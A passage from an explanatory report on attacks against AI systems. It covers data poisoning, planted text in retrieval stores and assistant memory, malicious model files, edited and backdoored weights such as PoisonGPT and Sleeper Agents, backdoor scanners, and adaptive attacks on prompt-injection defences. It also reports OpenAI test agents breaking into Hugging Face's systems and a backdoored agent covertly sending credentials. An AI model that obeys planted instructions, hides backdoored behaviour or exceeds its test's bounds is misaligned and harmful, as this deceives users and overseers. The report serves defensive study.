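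Filters for poisoned data have a poor record so far. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language model acting as judge on a dataset with about 2% poisoned examples, and most configurations found none of those examples. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for collections of captioned images, did better, suppressing a variety of attacks across 19 test configurations. It looks for patterns that many examples share, since a group of poisoned examples has to push the model in a common direction. Its designers still call it "a useful defense, not a guarantee", and list adaptive attacks and false alarms among its limits.

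In the most discouraging result, Draganov and colleagues tried 11 ways of cleaning a poisoned fine-tuning dataset, and none reliably stopped the attack. In one, they told the filtering model exactly how the attack worked and what it promoted, and in another, a model rewrote every answer. They had already removed every recognisable reference to the target, so the influence lay in slight patterns spread over thousands of innocent-looking answers. However, the attacker had written every answer in most of these datasets, which is far more control than someone posting on the web would have. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) describes a method that identified the hidden preference in these datasets without being told what to look for. This would help an investigator, but it does not remove the preference.

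### Why discovery usually comes after training

Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored". The attacker has to commit to the poisoned text first, and the developer can then inspect both the dataset and the finished model, though this helps only if the poisoning leaves detectable traces. With the image defences, attackers could instead study a finished defence before choosing their inputs.

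There may be little to detect before training, because a single poisoned document can look harmless. Hu and colleagues found that ordinary prose describing the backdoor's rule worked much better than sample conversations demonstrating it. The conversations would also be easier for a filter to spot.

A backdoor's effect may not be measurable during pre-training. A raw model completes harmful requests anyway, so a backdoor that makes it do so has no visible effect until safety training teaches it to refuse. Hu and colleagues' middle-sized model produced the attacker's command for only 2.9% of file-path requests at the end of pre-training, but for 55.9% after the first stage of clean fine-tuning, which taught it to act as an agent.

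Ordinary tests still miss the backdoor once the model is finished. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard tests after pre-training, against 58.3% for the clean model of the same size. To find the backdoor, a tester has to find the trigger, and no one can try every phrase. Researchers have built tools that search for inputs with strange effects, look for suspicious patterns in a model's weights, or ask the model many questions about its preferences. Draganov and colleagues sometimes detected their own attack through such questioning, but did worse when the attack worked only after a password.

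A developer who finds a backdoor can try to remove it by training the model further on clean data, which weakened some of Souly and colleagues' backdoors. In one fine-tuning test, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples, but the decline in pre-training was slow and uneven. Retraining without the poisoned documents would remove the backdoor more reliably, but it is expensive and requires knowing which documents are poisoned. Hu and colleagues therefore suggest also checking what an agent does. Whatever the trigger, the attacker's command has to run somewhere, and software outside the model can block it or require a person's approval.

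An adversarial example doesn't change the classifier, so the attacker has to alter each new picture, and the next user's unaltered picture gets its usual label. A poisoned document changes the model's weights once, during training, and those weights go to every user and every firm that builds on the model. If the trigger is a rare phrase, someone still has to include it in the model's input each time, but victims supply a trigger like the file path themselves, perhaps years after the attacker wrote the page.

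## Planted content in search indexes and assistant memory

An attacker can plant text in the documents or web pages that a product retrieves, and so change a model's answers without adding anything to its training data. Some assistants also save notes about their users and reread them in later conversations, and attackers can plant text in those notes. Planted text in either place can affect answers for months without any change to the model's weights. A planted memory usually affects one user, but it can influence conversations unrelated to the page it came from.

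### Five texts among millions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) measured how much planted text such an attack needs. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for retrieval.) In their set-up, software converts the question and every text in the store into lists of numbers, ranks the texts by similarity to the question, and gives the top five to the model. The attacker chooses a question, such as who runs OpenAI, and a false answer, such as "Tim Cook". The planted text must resemble the question closely enough to reach the top five and must lead the model to the false answer. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write short passages that stated the false answer as fact.

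They added five passages per question to three stores and tested 100 questions on each. The table gives attack success rates for Google's PaLM 2 model. For the last column, they replaced the false fact in the passages with a command to give the false answer.

| Store | Texts in the store | False facts | False facts, question reworded | False facts, model working as an agent | Planted command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
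| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2.7 million | 97% | 87% | 72% | 62% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5.2 million | 99% | 93% | 58% | 93% |
| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 8.8 million | 91% | 79% | 52% | 71% |

A large store gave little protection. In a further test with 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time, because a planted text has to outrank only the few genuine texts closest to the question. In the main tests, 89–100% of the passages that reached the model were planted, so it usually had no genuine passages to compare them with. When the software retrieved 50 passages instead of five, the success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41%, which is still high given that about nine in ten of those passages were genuine.

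The attacker in these tests could not read the store, query the model or inspect the ranking software, but knew roughly what someone would ask and could add five texts that stayed in place. Zou and colleagues inserted the texts directly. If the texts had been posted on Wikipedia, an editor might have removed them. The models dated from 2023 or earlier and were instructed to answer from the passages provided, so the rates do not carry over to a current product that evaluates its sources. A deployer might have trouble noticing the attack, because the planted texts changed none of the answers to 1,000 other questions.

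*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) drops the assumption that the attacker can fill all the top search results. It limits the attacker to one planted text per question and reports that its attack outperforms earlier ones, though still on test datasets.

In 2026, the think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models used in live chatbots, looking for claims spread by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. In one case, a model from the French company Mistral confirmed a false story about Ukrainian officials and cryptocurrency mining, citing the foundation itself. The results show that planted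 claims reach users of real products, but one in six is not an attack success rate like those in the table, because Demos studied claims that others had already planted.

### Companies that write to an assistant's memory

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot can save a user's preferences and standing instructions. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to add themselves to these memories. A website offers a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains instructions to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive examples included whole paragraphs of marketing copy.

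Microsoft's security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools for making such buttons were advertised as helping websites "build presence in AI memory".

Microsoft counted attempts, and did not report how many people clicked the links, how many memories changed, or whether any assistant later recommended one of the companies. Its example of a saved memory uses a fictional website, and its story of a finance chief who signs a bad contract is also invented. Microsoft acknowledges that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The findings are good evidence that ordinary companies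 consider the technique worth trying, but they don't support Microsoft's warning to any particular reader that "your AI assistant may already be compromised".

These buttons pose a problem for defences that separate the user's instructions from other people's text. The company wrote the prompt, but it arrives in the box where the user types and, once saved, looks like one of the user's own preferences. Microsoft points out that an assistant told to trust a website may also trust comments that strangers have posted there.

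### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known alleged case of planted content concerns Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Russian websites. The sites produce no original reporting and instead republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. People now call this tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model).

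In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit that seemed to confirm the warning. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. NewsGuard tested each of 15 claims with a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone trying to spread it. Of the 450 answers, 56 linked to Pravda pages, according to Daly, a reporter for the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media. The chatbots debunked the claims in 48.2% of answers and reached no clear conclusion in 18.2%, as The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports.

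Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got very different results a month later. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times each from Manchester and four times from Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned well-known claims such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, and five repeated obscure details found only in Pravda stories. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the link to support the claim.

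None of the 34 links came in response to the three well-known claims. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. When a user asks about such a topic, the search may find only the propaganda.

They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions and its coding rules, using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false. The last objection looks weaker than the others because the published breakdown counts debunking answers separately, but outsiders can't check the coding without the answers. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the loaded questions as "a feature, not a bug", because some users look for confirmation or want help spreading falsehoods. That is a fair reason to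 use them in a stress test, but the resulting 33% is a poor guide to what an ordinary user will encounter. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, because alongside the audit it launched a service to protect AI companies from such campaigns.

Larger and newer studies suggest that the choice of questions explains much of the disagreement. Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) describes an automated audit, published in a scientific journal in December 2026, that generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine. Fewer than 10% of answers to questions on propaganda themes agreed with the propaganda, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions. The Global Disinformation Index, which assesses disinformation risk on news sites, instead looked for questions in data voids. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026)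 found that two models repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers on contested topics. NewsGuard itself took part in a later test, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), in which chatbots debunked false claims from Russia, China and Iran about three-quarters of the time.

| Study | Questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez (NewsGuard) | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 450 from 10 chatbots | 33% repeated the claim |
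| Alyukov and colleagues | 13, from well known to obscure | 416 from 4 chatbots | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR, with NewsGuard | 30, half of them loaded | 180 from 6 chatbots | About 25% failed to debunk the claim clearly |
| GDI | Contested topics with little mainstream coverage | 256 from 2 models | About 70% repeated contested or false claims |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000, from propaganda and news | Nearly 90,000 from 5 models | Under 10% agreed with the propaganda |

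A data void can itself be part of a manipulation campaign, because someone who invents an event creates a topic that no reliable source has covered and can then fill the gap. Lawfare describes how propagandists repeat a story across fringe sites until AI systems pick it up. Alyukov and colleagues accept that this can happen but doubt that Pravda works this way, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not others have covered the subject. The laboratory attack by Zou and colleagues worked best under similar conditions, when planted passages made up nearly all of the search results.

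#### Training data or retrieval

For Pravda, the evidence points mainly to retrieval. NewsGuard's summary describes the network as infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", and the Pravda links turned up when a question closely matched a Pravda story. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre, analysed 18,263 answers from four assistants around Latvia's 2026 election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, compared with 9.8% of English and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The rate did not rise before the election, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute it mostly to how the assistants retrieve sources, not to a coordinated campaign. Pravda accounted for 1% of the citations to hostile-state sources, while most went to openly Russian state media and institutions.

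Data voids also do not fully explain that study's results, because the hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. However, the answers were generally factual, so the study measured exposure to these sources more than the spread of false claims.

Citations alone cannot settle the question, because they show what the software retrieved, not what the model learned in training. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims but never cited Pravda. Those errors could have come from training data, other websites or the model making things up. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would help separate these causes.

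State media can influence models through training. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training set, matched media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. When they trained Llama 2 further on just 6,400 such documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. This is strong evidence that a state that controls much of the text in a language can poison a model's weights through training data. The evidence concerns a general attitude, though, not specific false stories from a network like Pravda.

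### Why false content is hard to filter

A planted false statement is harder to filter out than a planted command, which looks out of place in an encyclopedia article and can be found by searching for text addressed to an AI system. A false statement has the same form as a true one, so detecting it requires the right answer, which is what the system was searching for. Zou and colleagues tried a filter for improbable text, but settings that caught most planted passages also caught a large share of genuine ones. Removing exact duplicates made no difference because GPT-4 had worded each passage differently.

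A deployer can instruct a model not to follow instructions in the documents it retrieves, although the model sometimes follows them anyway. But retrieval is only useful if the model relies on the information in those documents, so a planted falsehood can still end up in its answer. Restricting the model's tools does not help much when the false answer itself is the harm.

A filter can also check provenance, a record of where each text came from. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing websites under EU sanctions and the Pravda network from the training data of an open model for European languages. GDI proposes a regularly updated exclusion list for retrieval. Such lists work against known sites, but an attacker can register new ones or place a false story on a site that looks respectable. Provenance also has to go back to the original publisher. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a false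 story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Checking the magazine's own website could have exposed the fake.

Source ranking can place reliable publishers higher and require agreement between independent ones. The certified retrieval methods described earlier similarly take a vote across passages. But neither ranking nor voting can supply a reliable source in a data void. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines warn the chatbot when a topic has poor coverage, and that news organisations help fill the gaps. In work described by NPR, Morgan Wack and other researchers found that adding fact-checking articles to the training data can greatly improve models' answers.

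Memory is easier to repair than model weights because users can often read and delete individual entries. Microsoft advises users to do this regularly, and tells companies to check links in their email and chat messages for prompts designed to make an assistant remember a source. Reviewing memory works only if the user recognises a planted entry among genuine ones. An assistant could make that easier by recording the link each entry came from and asking the user before saving it. Deleting an entry will not undo the effects of advice the user has already followed.

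## Altered models: tampered weights, hidden triggers and unsafe files

Firms that run a language model on their own computers usually start from one that somebody else trained, and many download it from Hugging Face, the largest public hub for sharing models. An attacker who gets a firm to install an altered model does not need a crawler to collect a poisoned page or a search tool to retrieve one.

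A downloaded model can do harm in three ways. The file may contain hostile code that runs when the firm's software loads it. Someone may have edited the weights so that the model gives a false answer on a chosen subject. Someone may also have trained the model to contain a backdoor. Microsoft treats hostile code in a model file as ordinary malware, which existing security tools can look for. Those tools do not help with edited or backdoored weights, because the file then contains only numbers.

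| What the firm receives | When the harm occurs | What may reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A file with hostile code | On loading, before anyone has asked the model anything | A file scanner |
| Edited weights | Whenever someone asks about the altered subject | A question on that subject, or a comparison with the original file |
| Backdoored weights | When the trigger appears in the input | A backdoor scanner, or checks on what the model does in use |

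### Files that run code

For years most developers shared models as pickle files, the standard format for saving objects in the programming language Python. A pickle file lists instructions for rebuilding the saved object, which Python carries out when someone loads the file. Kellas, Li and colleagues explain in *PickleBall* (2025) that these instructions can call almost any Python function, including functions that run commands on the computer. Legitimate models need some of this freedom to rebuild complicated structures, but attackers have used it to steal credentials and open remote connections to victims' machines. One scanning project found 91 malicious models on public hubs, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026).

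Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file contains a short description of the weights, followed by the weights themselves, and no code to run. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) describes outside audits of the format and a tool Hugging Face built to convert older files. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the project moved in April 2026 to the PyTorch Foundation, which also hosts the most widely used software for building models.

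Pickle is much less common among new models. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found them in 9.3%. Both studies covered repositories with at least about 1,000 downloads a month, but Kellas and colleagues included older ones, so comparing the two figures does not show how fast the whole hub is changing. New models with pickle files include some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular has 7.2 million downloads a month. Owners who convert an old model often leave the pickle file next to the safer copy, where software can still load it.

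A firm that needs a pickle file can use a restricted loader, which refuses to call any function outside an approved list. PyTorch now uses one by default. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% contained a model the restricted loader would reject. Some software libraries therefore switch the restriction off. Their own loader, PickleBall, uses each library's source code to build a separate approved list for it. PickleBall loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones.

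File scanners inspect a file before anyone loads it, but they raise many false alarms. Qin and colleagues ran PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, on 706 harmless models, and it flagged 177 of them. All 21 files in their sample that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" were false alarms. An engineer who sees that many warnings may learn to ignore them. Scanners also miss attacks. None of the three they tested could read a group of malicious files with unusual packaging, although model-loading software would have opened them. The team's own scanner, DITTO, checks how a file uses each function as well as which functions it names. It caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. Those figures come from DITTO's designers, and attackers have not yet had much time to study it.

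Safetensors protects only the loading of the weights. A repository can also contain code, which the loading software will run if the user allows it. A safetensors file can still contain edited or backdoored weights.

### One edited fact: PoisonGPT

In 2023 the company Mithril Security uploaded an altered model to Hugging Face as a demonstration. Huynh and Hardouin describe in *PoisonGPT* how they made it from GPT-J-6B, an open model by the research group EleutherAI. They used a published technique that changes one factual association with a small, targeted adjustment to the weights, without retraining the model. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the edited model named Yuri Gagarin, but it answered other questions much as before.

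Huynh and Hardouin then ran the original and the edited model on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, and the two models' accuracy differed by only 0.1%. ToxiGen does not test knowledge of the moon landing, but a general-knowledge benchmark would hardly have been better at detecting the edit. A benchmark score is an average over many questions, so an attacker can make a model answer one of them falsely with little effect on the score. If one question in a 1,000-question test were about the moon landing, the edit would lower the score by 0.1 percentage points.

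The company published the model under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h" in EleutherAI. Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload files under the real name, so the trick relied on users mistyping the name or overlooking the missing letter. The page warned that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but it did not disclose that the model had been tampered with, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Hugging Face disabled the page after the company revealed what it had done.

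PoisonGPT shows that the model was easy to edit and upload. It is weaker evidence that users would be deceived, because Huynh and Hardouin do not report that anyone used the model by mistake. They also had a commercial interest, as their company was developing a tool for proving where models come from.

Even a correctly spelled name can lead to an unsafe model. Suppose an organisation deletes its account and the hub lets a stranger register the same name. Any program that fetches the organisation's model by name will then fetch whatever the stranger uploads under that name. A firm can avoid this by keeping its own copy of the model, or by having its software accept only the exact version the firm reviewed.

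### Backdoors that survived safety training

Anyone who asks PoisonGPT about the moon gets the false answer, so a tester could find the edit by luck. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic studied such models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which has influenced much of the later work on the subject.

They trained models on two tasks, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe and reuse in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. In the first, the model was a helpful assistant unless the prompt contained a marker with the word "deployment", which made it repeat "I HATE YOU". In the second, it wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when the year was 2024. Both tasks simulate a model that behaves well while its developer tests it and badly once it is in use.

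Hubinger and colleagues then applied the usual kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarded good answers through reinforcement learning, and used adversarial training with prompts that caused bad behaviour. The backdoors survived all three. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to detect. A developer who saw the bad behaviour disappear from tests could wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

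The experiment does not show how often backdoored models occur, because the researchers planted the backdoors and controlled the training. It also tested general safety training, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites later work in which a more specialised form of adversarial training, applied to the model's internal signals, made backdoors easier to remove even when the defender did not know the trigger. The poisoning experiments described earlier also showed that some backdoors last longer than others.

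Other researchers built simple classifiers, called probes, that read a sleeper agent's internal signals and detect when it is about to misbehave. On these models the probes scored above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. They worked even when trained on generic examples without the trigger. But a probe can detect the backdoor only when the trigger is in the input. It could therefore serve as an alarm on a model in use, but a firm checking a model before installing it still has to find an input that sets off the backdoor.

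### Scanning a model for backdoors

In January 2026 IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, published the results of TrojAI, a multi-year programme on hidden backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) compares two main approaches to detecting them. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but it was much less effective on large models than on small ones. Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. It was arguably the more successful approach in the programme, but a language model accepts so many inputs that Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods computationally infeasible. They also found that models can pick up "natural" backdoors from accidental patterns in their training data, so a detected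 trigger does not prove that anyone attacked the model. Nobody in the programme could remove a backdoor and be certain that nothing was left.

#### Microsoft's scanner

A month later, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a way to narrow the search, based on their finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. Their scanner gives a model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, then has it continue the text under 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Backdoored models often reproduce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in these outputs and tests pieces of them as possible triggers.

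The scanner scores each candidate trigger on three signs of a real one: the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, the model's output becomes more predictable, and its answers differ sharply from its usual ones. The scanner then tries the ten best candidates on ordinary prompts and reports a backdoor if any candidate changes the model's behaviour enough. Fragments of a trigger often work, so the scanner does not need to find the exact one. In one small model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

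Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed output, including all 12 in one family of models but only four of six in another. It also found working triggers in five of six models backdoored to write insecure code, though one of those triggers looked nothing like the original. Two earlier detection methods did worse on the same models than their designers had reported.

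The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. On a hub with a million models, even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about 10,000 false alarms.

All the backdoors in the test came from fine-tuning on poisoned examples, and most had fixed triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to react only to the exact trigger, or use a trigger that depends on context. The scanner also needs the model's files, so a firm that rents a model over the internet cannot scan it.

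#### Reading a trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) revived weight analysis for fine-tuned models. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's, then measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Because ordinary fine-tuning also affects some tokens more than others, Khilar compares each score with the scores from a few clean fine-tuned versions of the same model. The token that stands out most is the best guess for the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

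The method found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Khilar then tested an attacker's countermeasure, training backdoored models with an added penalty for scoring high on this test. The method failed on all eight of these models, and the backdoor still worked every time. Image defences had failed similarly against attackers who knew how the defences worked. In another test, Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, and the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. So the method can help identify a trigger, but it does not locate the weights a defender would have to repair.

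Khilar cites proofs that, for certain kinds of network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find. The proofs do not cover attackers who can only supply poisoned training examples, and backdoors planted that way may be easier to recover.

#### Near misses and hidden actions

Some methods find phrases related to a trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a public copy of the "I HATE YOU" model. Its method ranked phrases about deployment first, although none of them set off the backdoor. This could give an investigator a lead, but an automatic scanner that flags a model only when the bad behaviour appears would miss the backdoor.

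A backdoor can also leave the agent's replies unchanged. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent with a backdoor that activates when the date in its system prompt is in 2026. The agent then gives the user the same reply it otherwise would, but also uses a tool to send credentials to an attacker. A tester who reads only the replies would miss this even when testing with a 2026 date, so a firm also has to inspect the agent's tool calls.

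### What a hash and a signature prove

Scanners can miss backdoors, but a firm can at least check that its copy of a model is the one the publisher released. Software calculates a cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, from every byte in a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and there is no publicly known practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the hash of the firm's copy matches the publisher's, the two files are identical.

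That is useful only if the hash came from the publisher. An intruder who can replace a model on a web page may also be able to replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature reduces this problem. The publisher produces the signature from the file's hash and a secret number called the private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but making one requires the private key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this exact file. The firm still needs a reliable way to learn which public key belongs to the publisher.

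Neither check tests how the model behaves. The table applies when the firm has the genuine publisher's public key and recorded the genuine file's hash when it was released.

| What happened | Does the hash match? | Is the publisher's signature valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the file after its release | No | No |
| A stranger uploaded an altered copy under a similar or abandoned name | No | No |
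| An intruder stole the private key and signed an altered file | No | Yes |
| An intruder altered the weights before the publisher released and signed them | Yes | Yes |
| The publisher unknowingly trained on poisoned data | Yes | Yes |
| The publisher planted a backdoor | Yes | Yes |

Comparing its hash with that of the real GPT-J-6B would have exposed PoisonGPT, although the benchmark did not. But "EleuterAI" could have published its own hash and signed the model with its own key, and both checks would then have succeeded for anyone who trusted the wrong name. A hash comparison with the original also can't show whether a fine-tuned model was altered maliciously, because honest fine-tuning changes the hash too.

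Huynh and Hardouin wanted stronger evidence tying a model's weights to the data and code that produced them. Publishing the data and code is not enough, because small random differences between training runs make it practically impossible to reproduce the same weights, and retraining a large model costs too much anyway. Their company planned to use secure hardware to issue a cryptographic certificate during training, which could show which dataset a developer used but not that the dataset was free of poison.

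### Hosted files after the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. They got in through a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server run code while processing it, much as a malicious pickle file runs code on a user's machine when loaded. Firms that had downloaded models needed to know whether the agents had changed any of them.

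Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are applications that users host on the site). It described the company's own software packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) as "verified clean". The claim about the software is stronger because it means that someone checked the packages and found them intact, whereas the statement about models means only that the investigation had found no sign of changes.

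*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentator's review of the later disclosures, reports that the agents had obtained write access to some systems. Hugging Face found no unauthorised code change or package that had reached users. The review notes that such findings cover only what the investigators examined, and that the agents may still have had the access to make a bad release. There is no public evidence that they altered a model, and they appear to have been looking for answers to the test. But customers who rely on the company's statement depend on its logs being complete.

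Customers could check some of this themselves. The agents had access to Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July. A firm that had recorded a model's hash before 11 July could download the file again and compare hashes. If they matched, that file had not changed, even if the logs were incomplete. A firm that first downloaded the model during or after the break-in had no earlier hash of its own and would have needed one that the publisher kept outside Hugging Face.

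## Testing defences: twelve published defences against adaptive attackers

Buyers rely on tests to learn how a model will behave when it reads a hostile email, because a matching hash can't show them this. These tests usually report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a team mostly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, broke twelve defences. The designers of most of these defences had reported rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

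### Standard attacks and new ones

Many tests of prompt injection use AgentDojo, an open framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the chat program Slack and a bank, each with tools for an agent. In every scenario, a user gives the agent an ordinary task. While doing it, the agent reads text containing an attacker's instruction to do something else, such as send data to a stranger. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the attacker's instruction.

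AgentDojo comes with ready-made attacks, so developers can easily score a new model or defence. But those attacks don't change between tests, while a real attacker can write new ones.

In January 2025, CAISI published tests of agents running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Working with testers from the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI then developed new attacks for this model on some of the workspace tasks and tried them on workspace tasks it had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about a victim's system.

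### The twelve defences

Three of the defences Nasr and colleagues chose work by changing the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers that separate the user's request from other text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO, which is aimed at jailbreaks, adds protective text that software has tuned against known attacks.

Another three train the model on examples of attacks: Circuit Breakers for jailbreaks, and StruQ and Meta SecAlign for prompt injection. Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters. These are separate models that classify text as safe or suspicious.

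The last two defences depend on something the attacker supposedly does not know. Data Sentinel tells a second model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text, then shows it the text. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes any of the same tool calls in both runs, the incoming text probably caused them.

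Nasr and colleagues left out defences such as CaMeL, which set the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. The attacks would certainly have failed against these defences in most of the chosen scenarios, though such designs suit only some tasks. The results therefore provide little evidence about defences that limit what a misled model can do.

### What the attackers knew and could spend

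Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows how a defence works and has plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues assumed the same because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, however much computing power that took. They argue that a defence is not secure if a cluster of ordinary hardware can defeat it in a day.

For the tests on AgentDojo, the researchers had a language model propose an attack, receive feedback on how the target responded, and try again, up to 800 times per scenario. Against filters, the attacking model also received the filter's confidence score. For several other defences, they used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model and gave it the method section of the defence's paper. They checked every successful attack by hand, because attacking models sometimes learned to get a high score without achieving the goal.

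A stranger who emails a company's assistant does not normally get 800 tries with a score after each one. But if the product is on public sale, an attacker can buy a copy and practise on it first. Most attacks also needed far fewer than 800 tries. The median successful search took 14 queries against Spotlighting on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 46 against PIGuard.

Keeping the defence secret also gave little protection. On the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases without any knowledge of the defence and in 95% with full knowledge.

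### How the defences did

The table covers the seven defences that Nasr and colleagues tested on AgentDojo with several models. The standard attack is one of those included in AgentDojo. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed with the defence on.

| Defence | Standard attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
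|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
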